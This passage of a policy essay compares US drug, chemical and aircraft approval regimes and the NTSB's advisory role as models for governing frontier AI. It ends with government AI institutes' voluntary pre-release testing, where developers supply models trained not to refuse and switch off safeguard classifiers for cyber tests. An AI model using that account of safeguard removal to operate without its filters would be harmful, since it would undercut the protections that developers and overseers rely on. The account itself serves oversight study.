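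Congress has been slow as well. In December 2025, the Senate passed a bill that would require many aircraft to carry equipment showing pilots the traffic around them. The following July, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy was still asking Congress to act and said the country was "no closer today" to addressing many of the safety gaps behind the collision, according to WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026).

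### What an AI evaluator lacks

An AI evaluator is in much the same position as the working group. It warns of harm that has not happened yet, and its evidence is often a score in a simulation. Unlike an airline after a crash, a developer can argue that the simulation was unrealistic.

The NTSB also often sends its recommendations to regulators that can make them compulsory. About a third of the recommendations it closed in 2025 had gone to federal transport regulators. The FAA, for example, can impose a change on every US airline and ground a type of aircraft, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Companies that receive recommendations know that their regulator can read them too, so some of their cooperation may come from the regulator's power rather than from respect for the NTSB. Most AI evaluators have no regulator that can enforce their advice.

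Without waiting for a disaster, a government could give an AI evaluator two of the NTSB's other advantages: a legal right to a reasoned reply and a public record of what the recipient then did. But the NTSB's timetable would be too slow for AI. The agency spent a year investigating the Washington collision and normally gives recipients several years to act. An AI developer may replace a model before the first 90-day reply is due.

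## Drug approval in the United States

Unlike the NTSB, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not have to persuade another body to act, because it can keep a new drug off the market by refusing to approve it. New drugs have needed this affirmative approval since 1962. For the previous 24 years, the FDA worked under deemed clearance, which let a new drug go on sale unless the agency objected in time.

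### Sixty days to object

In 1937 a Tennessee company, S.E. Massengill, sold a common antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze. The company had checked the product's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation of AI. More than 100 people died. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* notes that the company's only offence was to call the product an "elixir", a name reserved for solutions in alcohol.

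Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the next year. A manufacturer now had to send the FDA an application with evidence that a new drug was safe. If the agency did not reject the application within 60 days, the application took effect and the company could start selling the drug. The FDA could not demand evidence that the drug worked.

In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already sold in Germany and many other countries. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had just joined the agency. It was the second she had reviewed, and her supervisors expected a sleeping pill to be "a very easy one", according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). If she had done nothing, Merrell could have started selling the drug that November.

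Kelsey thought the safety evidence was poor. Under the law, she could hold the drug back without rejecting it only by asking for more information, which restarted the 60 days. She did this several times, an FDA historian explains in WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024). According to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, she held out despite constant pressure from the company. Merrell was still waiting for approval in November 1961, when German doctors linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. Merrell withdrew its application the following March.

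Kelsey had in effect turned a 60-day limit into a veto. David Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), attributed the outcome to luck and to "dedication and courage which any system would be unwise to assume as typical". A less confident or busier reviewer could have let thalidomide through by missing the deadline.

Some Americans still received thalidomide despite Kelsey's persistence, because companies could give unapproved drugs to doctors for "investigational" use with almost no supervision. Merrell had distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to 1,200 doctors. Seidman reports that about 20,000 patients took the drug, including 624 whom doctors reported as pregnant, and that ten deformed babies were born to women who had taken these American supplies early in pregnancy. The doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

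### The process since 1962

The Kefauver-Harris amendments, which Congress passed in October 1962, reversed the default. The FDA now had 180 days to evaluate an application, but if it took longer, the drug stayed off the market. Companies also had to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug worked. To close the investigational loophole, they had to submit their plans for human trials in advance, as the University of Chicago Magazine's *Keeping watch* notes. (Congress made a similar change for new chemicals in 2016.)

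The old rule still applies at the start of today's process. After laboratory and animal tests, a company asks the FDA for permission to test the drug on people, and the trial may begin after 30 days unless the agency orders a "clinical hold". An ethics committee must also approve the trial. The system therefore uses deemed clearance for a trial in a few dozen volunteers, but requires affirmative approval before the drug can be sold to what might be millions of patients.

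Human trials usually have three phases. In the first, researchers give the drug to 20 to 100 people to find a safe dose. In the second, they look for signs of benefit in up to a few hundred patients. In the third, they compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in thousands of patients. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, mostly because their makers abandon them after disappointing results.

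The company then files for approval. The FDA takes 60 days to check that the application is complete. For most new drugs, it aims to decide within ten months after that, or six for "priority" drugs that would be a major advance. Its own doctors and statisticians reanalyse the trial data, and inspectors may visit the factory. The agency either approves the drug for specific uses or writes to the company listing what is wrong, and the company can do more work and reapply. After approval, the FDA can require further studies, add warnings or withdraw the drug.

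All this made applications much longer. One manufacturer, Parke-Davis, submitted 430 pages for a drug it marketed in 1958 and about 72,000 pages for an anaesthetic in 1968, according to Seidman.

### The cost of drugs that arrived late or never

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) tried to measure how much patients had lost because of the 1962 law. He estimated that it had cut the number of new drugs from 41 a year to 16, according to Casey Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* (2021). Patients would have lost nothing if the 25 drugs missing each year were useless, so Peltzman looked for signs that doctors had been wasting money on useless drugs before the law. If they had, demand for a new drug should have fallen as doctors learned that it didn't work. He compared demand just after launch with demand four years later and found little difference.

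Peltzman concluded that the law saved patients about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but cost them $300–400 million in lost drugs and information, and another $50 million because established drugs faced less competition. The net loss was similar to a 5–10% tax on every prescription.

The calculation depends on doctors noticing when a drug does not work. Seidman points out that a doctor learns little from experience without large controlled experiments, and typically relies on what the manufacturer says. Many patients would get better without the drug, but it gets the credit. The FDA's review of drugs it had cleared under the 1938 rule also counts against Peltzman. By 1984, the agency had judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective, and doctors had been prescribing many of them for decades.

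Defenders of the law also argued that the decline in new drugs began before 1962 and occurred in other countries too. But Peltzman found that American introductions of new drugs had fallen 54% relative to British ones, so a worldwide trend cannot explain the whole decline.

William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared Britain and the United States drug by drug and found that the United States had lagged well behind between 1962 and 1971. This delay became known as the "drug lag". Such a lag can cause or prevent deaths, depending on the drug. Several beta-blockers, which treat heart disease, reached British patients years before American ones, and some of them prevent deaths after a heart attack. Another beta-blocker, practolol, went on sale in Britain in 1970 and damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen. Its maker withdrew it a few years later, and it was never sold in the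 United States.

Mulligan thinks Peltzman was broadly right, but adds a harm that Peltzman's calculations left out. While people wait for an approved treatment, some turn to remedies outside the FDA's control that may be neither safe nor effective. His example is the months before the approval of Covid-19 vaccines.

### Approvals just before a deadline

In response to complaints about slow reviews, drug companies agreed in 1992 to pay fees to fund more reviewers, and in return the FDA promised to decide 90% of applications by target dates. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. No law forces the agency to meet the targets, and a drug does not automatically go on sale when the agency misses one. But by 2008 the fees covered about half of the agency's spending on new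 drug reviews, and Congress has to renew them every five years.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, reported that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have later safety problems. They counted drugs that the FDA withdrew for safety reasons or gave a "black box" warning, the most serious kind. The FDA said it could not reproduce their numbers, and Carpenter published corrected figures that July. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% had later problems, compared with 5% of 226 others (KFF Health News, *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*).

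Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few mistakes could change the result. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings and said that more were missing from the FDA's records. An FDA official objected that the agency approves the vast majority of drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. In Carpenter's data, only 88 of 314 drugs were approved in that period, so the two sides must have classified approvals differently.

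*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) repeated the work with more data and found a clear effect on timing. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had dropped nearly twelvefold from its peak. Before 1992, approvals did not peak at six months. When the deadline for other drugs moved from 12 months to 10 in 1997, their peak moved with it.

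The effect on safety is less certain. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Carpenter and colleagues suspected that reviewers under pressure rushed the final stage, when the agency settles label warnings and plans for managing known risks. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that the data contained errors and the analysis ignored other obvious explanations. After they corrected for both, the link was no longer statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist and Carpenter was defending earlier work, so both sides had a stake in the result.

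A research brief from the Cato Institute (2021) describes a similar pattern around informal deadlines. Drug agencies around the world approve more drugs at the end of the month and the end of the year, and seem to screen those drugs less strictly. The brief suggests holding some of them for a second review before final approval. Altogether, the evidence is strong that deadlines bunch decisions, but only suggestive that the bunched decisions are worse. Even a reviewer with veto power may approve a drug too early for fear of missing a target.

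### One threshold for every disease

Under the conventional standard, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking effective in a trial by luck, so if companies tested 1,000 useless drugs in one trial each, about 25 would pass. With a stricter threshold, fewer would pass, but more drugs that work would also fail unless companies ran larger and slower trials.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated which threshold would do the least total harm for each of 25 deadly diseases. They estimated the harm from each kind of error using data on how much death and disability the disease causes. For pancreatic cancer, the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%, which would let through roughly 240 to 280 of every 1,000 useless drugs. Most of these patients die soon and have no good treatment, so taking a useless drug does them comparatively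 little harm, while going without one that works could be fatal. For prostate cancer, which kills more slowly and has better treatments, the best threshold was 1.2–1.5%, stricter than the usual one.

By this reckoning, the FDA makes too many false alarms for some diseases and too many misses for others. The numbers depend on how bad each error is assumed to be, and not everyone accepts the general idea. A blog post from the BMJ, a medical journal, called an earlier version of the proposal "a bad idea". A loose standard could fill the market with drugs that don't help dying patients but cause side effects and cost money. It could also make it harder to find out later whether the drugs work, since patients who can get a drug from their doctor have less reason to join a trial that might give them a placebo.

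### The advisory committees

Before deciding whether to approve a drug, the FDA can ask a committee of outside experts to discuss it in public and vote. The agency does not have to follow the vote. The committees are therefore a test of advice within a binding system, because they advise a regulator that can block the drug rather than the company that wants to sell it.

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 at which committees voted. The FDA went against the committee in 22% of them, and was stricter than the committee in three-quarters of those disagreements. It made a more restrictive decision after 23% of favourable votes, according to MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019). The study's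 totals imply that it made a more lenient decision after roughly a fifth of unfavourable votes.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied 409 meetings on drugs from 2010 to 2021 and followed the outcomes for longer. Overall, the agency's actions matched 88% of votes. For votes on new drugs, the result depends on when one looks:

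| Committee's vote | FDA action matched after one year | FDA action matched by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

(The last column leaves out eight votes that a later vote replaced.) A year after the vote, the FDA had followed negative advice about as often as positive advice. But it eventually approved a third of the drugs that a committee had voted against, with a median wait of almost two years. Many of the drugs' makers probably came back with new evidence, so these approvals did not necessarily overrule the advice. Still, the FDA seldom asked the committee about the new evidence.

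These rates do not show how much the votes influenced the FDA, because the agency and its advisers see the same trial results and would often agree anyway. Daval and colleagues add that the FDA may also organise a meeting in a way that favours the answer it wants. The earlier study is more telling because it found that disagreement was more common when the committee was divided. That could mean that the agency finds a clear vote hard to ignore, or only that clear votes come from clear evidence.

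The FDA also usually decides whether to hold a committee meeting at all. The number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. An earlier study cited by Daval and colleagues found that committees reviewed more than half of the new drugs approved in 2010, but only 6% in 2021.

The best-known disagreement concerned aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure. It later analysed more of the data and reported that patients on a high dose had declined slightly more slowly in one trial, though not in the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

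The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 through accelerated approval, which allows approval based on an effect on a biological measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The measure was the removal of amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. The FDA had not asked its advisory committee about using accelerated approval. Three committee members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later worked on the Daval study.

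The FDA rarely approves a drug against its advisory committee's advice. Citeline's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* reports a study that found six such approvals in six years. The public vote against aducanumab did not stop the FDA from approving it, but it gave doctors and insurers an official reason to doubt the drug. Some large hospitals refused to administer it. In 2022 Medicare, the government health insurance programme for older Americans, decided to pay for it only in clinical trials. Biogen sold very little of the drug and abandoned it in 2024.

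### Speed and independence since 2025

In December 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced that the agency would by default require one main trial instead of the traditional two, as Joanne Eglovitch (2025) reported in *This Week at FDA*. At the usual threshold, a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial by luck and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two independent trials. The practical effect is smaller than this difference, because the FDA already often accepted a single trial with other supporting evidence.

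The agency has also started a voucher scheme that aims to review selected drugs in one to two months. Under this scheme, it approved the first gene therapy for genetic hearing loss in April 2026, according to Xtalks' *Marty Makary steps down as FDA commissioner after complaints*. If rushing the final stages does cause safety problems, these drugs are an obvious place to look for them, but black box warnings often take years to appear.

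Makary left in May 2026 after disagreements with the White House over drug approvals, flavoured e-cigarettes and an abortion pill, according to AJMC's *Makary to Resign as FDA Commissioner* (2026). Medical Economics cites a Wall Street Journal report that the FDA authorised some flavoured e-cigarettes that month only after President Trump pressed Makary, who had been refusing. Drugs and e-cigarettes have separate approval processes, but the FDA commissioner oversees both. In August Trump nominated Heidi Overton, a White House aide, to replace him (Eglovitch, *Trump taps Heidi Overton as next FDA Commissioner*, 2026).

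The FDA's drug review centre changed heads six times between January 2025 and May 2026, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *President Trump Nominates New FDA Commissioner*. In September, the FDA named permanent heads for that centre and its counterpart for vaccines and other biological products, RAPS (2026) reports. The turnover had not slowed reviews in the first quarter of 2025, according to the Pink Sheet's *US FDA, Advisory Committees Rarely Disagree*, but most of the changes came later. Kelsey could resist Merrell because the company had no power over her job, but a commissioner lacks that protection against a President, who can replace them.

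### Whether the model fits AI

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, who also worked on the deadline studies, asked whether frontier models could go through a similar process, called approval regulation, in which a government licence depends on the results of required experiments. They found that AI lacks the conditions that make this work for drugs in four ways, and concluded that a simple copy of the FDA would be a poor fit. Governments might get closer to a workable system, they wrote, by learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving the tests.

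One problem is defining the product. A pill approved in March contains the same molecule in September, but a developer can retrain an AI model, connect it to new tools or remove a safeguard. A regulator could approve a model only in a stated configuration and require a new application for major changes, much as the FDA requires an application when a company wants to sell an old drug for a new use. This would work only if the regulator could say which changes are major, and developers update their models far more often than drug companies find new uses for a drug.

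Carpenter and Ezell also point out that the harm from AI is deeply uncertain. A drug trial can estimate how many patients in a thousand will suffer liver damage. Nobody can run a comparable trial to estimate the chance that a model will help someone cause a catastrophe, since the result depends on who tries and what defences they meet. Regulators could respond by setting a pass mark in advance for something testers can measure, such as whether a model can take over a hardened network. Drug testing was also crude when Congress first required it. Much of the evidence companies submitted under the 1938 Act was testimonials from doctors, and better trials came after the law demanded them. But a pass mark based on network attacks would not catch a danger that nobody had thought to test for.

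The third difficulty is that the risks can spread. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it, whereas a model that attacks computer systems harms people who never used it. It might do so while still inside the company, before anybody applies for approval. *Certified Safe* therefore proposes starting the review earlier. A developer planning to use more than a set amount of computing power would need permission before training, much as drug companies need permission before human trials, and would then have to pass agreed tests before release. The proposal still lists secret use inside the company among its main enforcement problems. Thalidomide shows that harm before approval is a real risk, since thousands of Americans took it while the FDA was still refusing to approve it.

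A drug application has one sponsor who answers for the evidence, whereas several companies may share responsibility for an AI product. One may train the model, another adapt it and a third sell it to the public. A law could treat the original developer as the sponsor and put separate duties on companies that adapt the model. Those duties would be hard to enforce if anyone can download the model's weights.

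## New chemicals and new aircraft: binding approval with too few examiners

The FDA eased its shortage of reviewers by charging drug companies fees and hiring more staff. Two other US agencies that can refuse approval have had far fewer experts than their work requires. The EPA, which reviews new industrial chemicals, has let a backlog form. The FAA, which certifies new aircraft designs, delegates most of the examination to the manufacturers' employees.

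### The chemicals law before and after June 2016

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), a company must notify EPA before it makes or imports a new chemical. Until June 2016, the company could start production after 90 days unless EPA found an unreasonable risk and acted on it (GAO, *EPA Chemical Reviews*, 2023). Congress then switched to affirmative approval, as it had done for drugs in 1962. A company must now wait until EPA has made a formal determination about the chemical's risk and imposed any restrictions it thinks necessary.

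Before the change, EPA made a formal determination on only about 20% of notices and "dropped" the rest from review, according to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. Michal Freedhoff, who helped negotiate the 2016 law and later ran EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, told the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works in *A Legislative Hearing to Examine a Discussion Draft* (2026) that sometimes EPA was reasonably confident a dropped chemical was safe, and sometimes the 90 days ran out before it could act. The statistics don't distinguish between these cases.

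EPA restricts a new chemical in two main ways. A consent order binds the company that filed the notice, for example by capping production or requiring tests. A use rule requires anyone who wants to use the chemical in a new way to notify EPA first.

Consent orders and use rules both became much more common after 2016. EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* shows that companies filed 1,883 full notices from 2013 to 2015. In those years EPA issued 98 consent orders and 383 separate use rules, equivalent to about 5% and 20% of the notices, though some of the rules were for notices from earlier years. Between June 2016 and April 2025, EPA finished with 2,267 notices and cleared 1,001 of them, or 44%, with restrictions, nearly all by order. It cleared 777 more without such restrictions, though it attached use rules to some of these. Richard Engler, a chemist who testified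 for an industry coalition at the same Senate hearing, estimated that 85–90% of new chemicals now face one kind of restriction or the other.

EPA has rarely refused a chemical outright. It kept 23 off the market, at least until the company supplied more information, and a federal appeals court threw out nine of those decisions. Companies withdrew another 466 notices, and some of those withdrawals may have amounted to refusals.

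The change in the law cannot explain all of the increase in restrictions, because the share rose and fell sharply while the law stayed the same:

| Fiscal year | Cleared without restrictions | Cleared with restrictions | Restricted share of cleared notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 80 | 271 | 77% |
| 2018 | 42 | 151 | 78% |
| 2019 | 267 | 79 | 23% |
| 2020 | 177 | 92 | 34% |
| 2021 | 79 | 53 | 40% |
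| 2022 | 34 | 83 | 71% |
| 2023 | 20 | 86 | 81% |
| 2024 | 40 | 132 | 77% |

The first Trump administration began clearing many chemicals with a use rule instead of an order, and often assumed that workers would wear protective equipment. The Biden administration dropped both practices in 2021. How officials read the law therefore seems to have mattered about as much as the law itself. The 2016 amendments also require EPA to consider "reasonably foreseen" uses as well as those the company intends, and forbid it to weigh costs. Some chemicals would have faced new restrictions under these criteria even if Congress had kept deemed clearance.

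### The queue

EPA is supposed to finish each review in 90 days, but GAO found that from 2017 to 2022 the agency typically met that deadline for less than 10% of ordinary notices. In most of those years, around 70% or more took over 180 days. A tenth of the notices companies filed in 2018 were still under review in May 2022.

EPA disputes that it missed these deadlines. Its rules let a company voluntarily suspend the 90-day review period, and EPA told GAO that it obtained a suspension in almost every case that ran past 90 days. But few companies are likely to feel free to refuse, because EPA might then have to decide on incomplete evidence, which could mean heavier restrictions. OIRA gets extra time from the agencies it reviews in much the same way.

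EPA used to have about 300 cases under review at any time, but by January 2017 it had about 600. Part of the increase came from EPA restarting 337 reviews under the new rules, according to the American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical companies. The queue should have shrunk once EPA had dealt with those, but in April 2025 EPA still had 564 cases, including requests for exemptions. The trade group's page *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) counts 453 full notices under review in May 2026, of which 416 had passed the 90-day deadline and 307 had waited more than a year. Companies were responsible for some of the delay. For about a third of the open notices in April 2025, EPA was waiting for the company to send information or sign an order.

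The backlog persisted even though companies filed far fewer full notices, about 180 a year from 2019 to 2024, down from about 620 a year from 2010 to 2015. Applications for the shorter review of low-volume chemicals fell too, so companies switching to that route does not explain the drop. The number of new chemicals that companies began to make or import fell from about 380 a year to about 130.

The American Chemistry Council blames the drop in filings on the 2016 law and uncertainty about review times. Fees probably contributed, since EPA raised the standard fee for a notice from $2,500 to $16,000 in October 2018, and filings halved over the following year. Some of the missing chemicals may have been dangerous ones that companies now know not to propose. EPA's figures do not distinguish these from useful chemicals that companies kept out of the American market.

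The most obvious cause of the queue is a staff shortage. EPA now had to make a determination on every notice instead of a fifth of them, but its budget for chemicals stayed roughly level until 2022. That year the office had 305 staff but estimated that it needed 374. In June 2022 its new chemicals division had only two human health assessors, the specialists who judge whether a chemical could make people ill. A 2020 reorganisation had also moved about 15% of new-chemical reviewers to work on existing chemicals. According to Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, EPA's inspector general also found that reviewers lacked standard procedures for key tasks.

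Reviews of genetically engineered microbes suggest that affirmative approval need not be slow. They fall under the same law and 90-day limit, and from 2017 to 2022 EPA met the limit in 65% to 97% of cases each year. But it finished only about 10 to 40 of these reviews a year and cleared nearly all the microbes without restrictions, so the cases may have been easier.

### Two readings of the delay

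Industry representatives argue that slow reviews can harm health as well as business. More than 86,000 chemicals are already on EPA's list, and most have never had a safety evaluation. If a new solvent is safer than an old one, delaying its review keeps the old one in use longer. In GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025), 16 of 19 manufacturers reported delays, and six said that the process gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. GAO did not check their accounts, and the sample was too small to represent the industry.

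Engler also objected to the restrictions themselves, arguing that EPA restricts chemicals that could be harmful in principle even when nobody is likely to be exposed to a dangerous amount. He compared this to making every swimmer use a shark cage because sharks and swimmers share the same ocean. He told senators that his coalition did not want "bad decisions faster".

An environmental health group told GAO that speed was the wrong measure, because Congress wanted a thorough evaluation before a chemical reached the market. The group thought companies could shorten the wait by sending complete information at the start. EPA's figures partly support this. The agency studied 94 reviews that it had to redo after companies sent new information, and found that the rework could add months.

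Environmental groups also complain that EPA approves chemicals it does not understand. In August 2026, the Sierra Club and CHIPS Communities United sued over consent orders for two chemicals used to make semiconductors, as Bergeson (2026) reports in *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*. Their lawyers say EPA identified possible risks of cancer and sudden death but admitted it lacked the data to calculate them. The orders let production begin but require test results before it can continue past set limits. If the lawyers are right, requiring affirmative approval ensures that EPA makes a decision, but EPA may still lack the evidence to make a good one.

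In February 2026, Senate Republicans proposed sorting notices into faster and slower tracks and letting EPA-accredited outside bodies do some of the work. Freedhoff said that parts of the draft resembled a return to the 1976 law, because a chemical could enter the market if EPA ran out of time, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review*. The law firm, where Engler works, saw only one way this could happen under the draft. Democrats also objected to a clause letting EPA restrict a chemical only if it was "more likely than not" to pose an unreasonable risk. Senator Alex Padilla pointed out that a 45% chance of causing cancer would not meet that test. Environmental groups called the draft "worse than we could have imagined", according to Borst (2026) in *Senate Republicans release draft TSCA reform bill*.

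Congress postponed the changes as the midterm elections approached. It has extended EPA's power to charge companies fees only until 11 December 2026 (Bergeson 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*). EPA has lost more of its examiners. Freedhoff told senators in March that the office had about 40 fewer staff than at the end of the Biden administration, when it had roughly 360.

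### Manufacturers' employees as examiners

The FAA avoids such a queue by delegating. In 2004, GAO reported that private individuals and organisations did more than 90% of the agency's certification work. In 2019, the FAA's acting head told senators that doing all of it in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. The FAA would also struggle to hire them, since many of the people who understand a new aircraft best already work for the company that designed it. Proposals for licensed private AI verifiers rest on a similar argument about expertise.

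To get a new design certified, the manufacturer draws up plans that list the safety rules and explain how it will show that the aircraft meets each one. The FAA decides which of these rules its own engineers will check the aircraft against. Authorised employees of the manufacturer check the rest on the FAA's behalf, and the FAA then issues the certificate.

The FAA used to choose these employees, and they reported directly to it. Under a system Boeing adopted in 2009, the company chose them and they reported to its managers. By the time of the 737 MAX crashes, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked under this system, and an FAA office of around 45 people oversaw them.

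### How the 737 MAX software passed review

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a new Airbus. The MAX's larger engines sat further forward than those on earlier 737s, which made the nose tend to rise in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail.

Two investigations reconstructed how this software was approved. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in October 2019. The Democratic majority on the House transportation committee published its report in September 2020.

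The House report describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. Safety assessments normally assumed a response within four seconds, and the pilot judged the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about the test, although some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about it.

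In 2013, Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new could mean more certification work and more pilot training. Boeing had a strong reason to avoid the training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

The FAA at first kept approval of the relevant safety assessment for its own engineers, but later delegated it to Boeing. Then, in 2016, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, allowing the software to activate at low speed and move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. It relied on a single sensor and could activate again after the pilots corrected it. The international panel found that Boeing had not updated key certification documents to reflect the change. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, FAA test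 pilots knew about the change, but key FAA certification engineers did not. The FAA also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and certified the aircraft in March 2017.

In October 2018 a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after a faulty sensor reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 for the same reason. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The FAA could have refused the certificate, demanded a second sensor or required simulator training, but the officials who held these powers did not know how the software worked and so had no reason to use them. The international panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. A veto is only as effective as the examination it is based on, and in this case the people who knew the most about the software worked for the company seeking approval.

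The panel also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its authorised employees. In a 2016 company survey that the House committee obtained, 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Delegation was only one of the causes. Republicans on the House committee rejected the majority's report as partisan, and an expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system, including delegation, was effective overall. An FAA engineer who received the same outdated documents might have approved them too. The FAA also made a serious mistake with work it had not delegated. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software, but the agency let the aircraft keep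 flying while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded the 737 MAX only after the second crash, when many other countries had already done so.

Failures of delegation are also harder to detect than a backlog. A chemical company knows how long it has waited, and its trade association can publish the total. But nobody outside Boeing could have counted the safety assessments that its employees had approved on false assumptions, and the first public sign of trouble was a crash.

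### Reforms since 2020

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and managers who interfere with these employees can be fined. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without the pilot's input. For critical design features, the FAA must also check assumptions about how pilots will react, such as the four-second assumption, before it delegates the remaining findings.

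The law also created an expert panel to examine how manufacturers use their delegated powers. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing had reorganised the work so that managers had less opportunity to interfere, but that managers could still retaliate against authorised employees, for example through decisions about pay.

In 2019 the FAA also took over the checks on every new 737 MAX before delivery, which it had previously shared with Boeing. Even so, in January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because Boeing workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place. The fault was in manufacturing, not design, but the NTSB found that weak FAA oversight had contributed to it.

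In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years. That September it let Boeing resume some of the final checks on 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with the company and the FAA taking alternate weeks. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to spend more time watching the production line.

Closer examination may have lengthened the wait for new designs. At the end of 2025 the FAA had still not certified two other versions of the aircraft, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, years after Boeing had planned to deliver them. Part of the delay came from Boeing having to redesign an engine anti-icing system that could overheat. The 2020 law would also have required newly certified aircraft to have a modern system for alerting pilots to faults, starting in December 2022. As that deadline approached with neither version ready, Congress exempted both on condition that Boeing add other safety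 improvements.

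## Testing of AI models by agreement with government institutes

UK AISI and CAISI often know a good deal about the AI models they test, but they cannot block a model's release or require a developer to submit one for testing. Developers give them access voluntarily, under agreements that grew out of promises made at an international summit. The FAA, by contrast, had the power to refuse to certify the 737 MAX, but its engineers did not know enough about the software to do so.

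### From Bletchley Park to signed agreements

In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where it announced its AI safety institute. Leading developers at the summit, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed that governments should help test their next models before and after release. The agreement set no dates and named no models, and in April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed the institute anything close to pre-release access.

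At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. In principle, this made a company's own findings binding on it. But each company would choose its own thresholds and judge whether a model had exceeded them, much as companies rate their own remaining risk under European data protection law.

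Access improved that summer. Anthropic gave the British institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launching it in June. In August CAISI, then under its old name, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release, and in return it would suggest safety improvements. NIST announced the agreements without publishing their full text, and mentioned no duty to follow the suggestions. CAISI signed more agreements in May 2026.

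### What testers can see and publish

The most useful access goes well beyond what a customer gets. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had given UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models trained not to refuse requests, and the reasoning of the systems that monitor for misuse. For its cyber tests, AISI usually has the developer switch off the classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests. AISI calls this common practice, because it shows the most a model can do. But a developer can then reply that the public version is safer than the one AISI tested.

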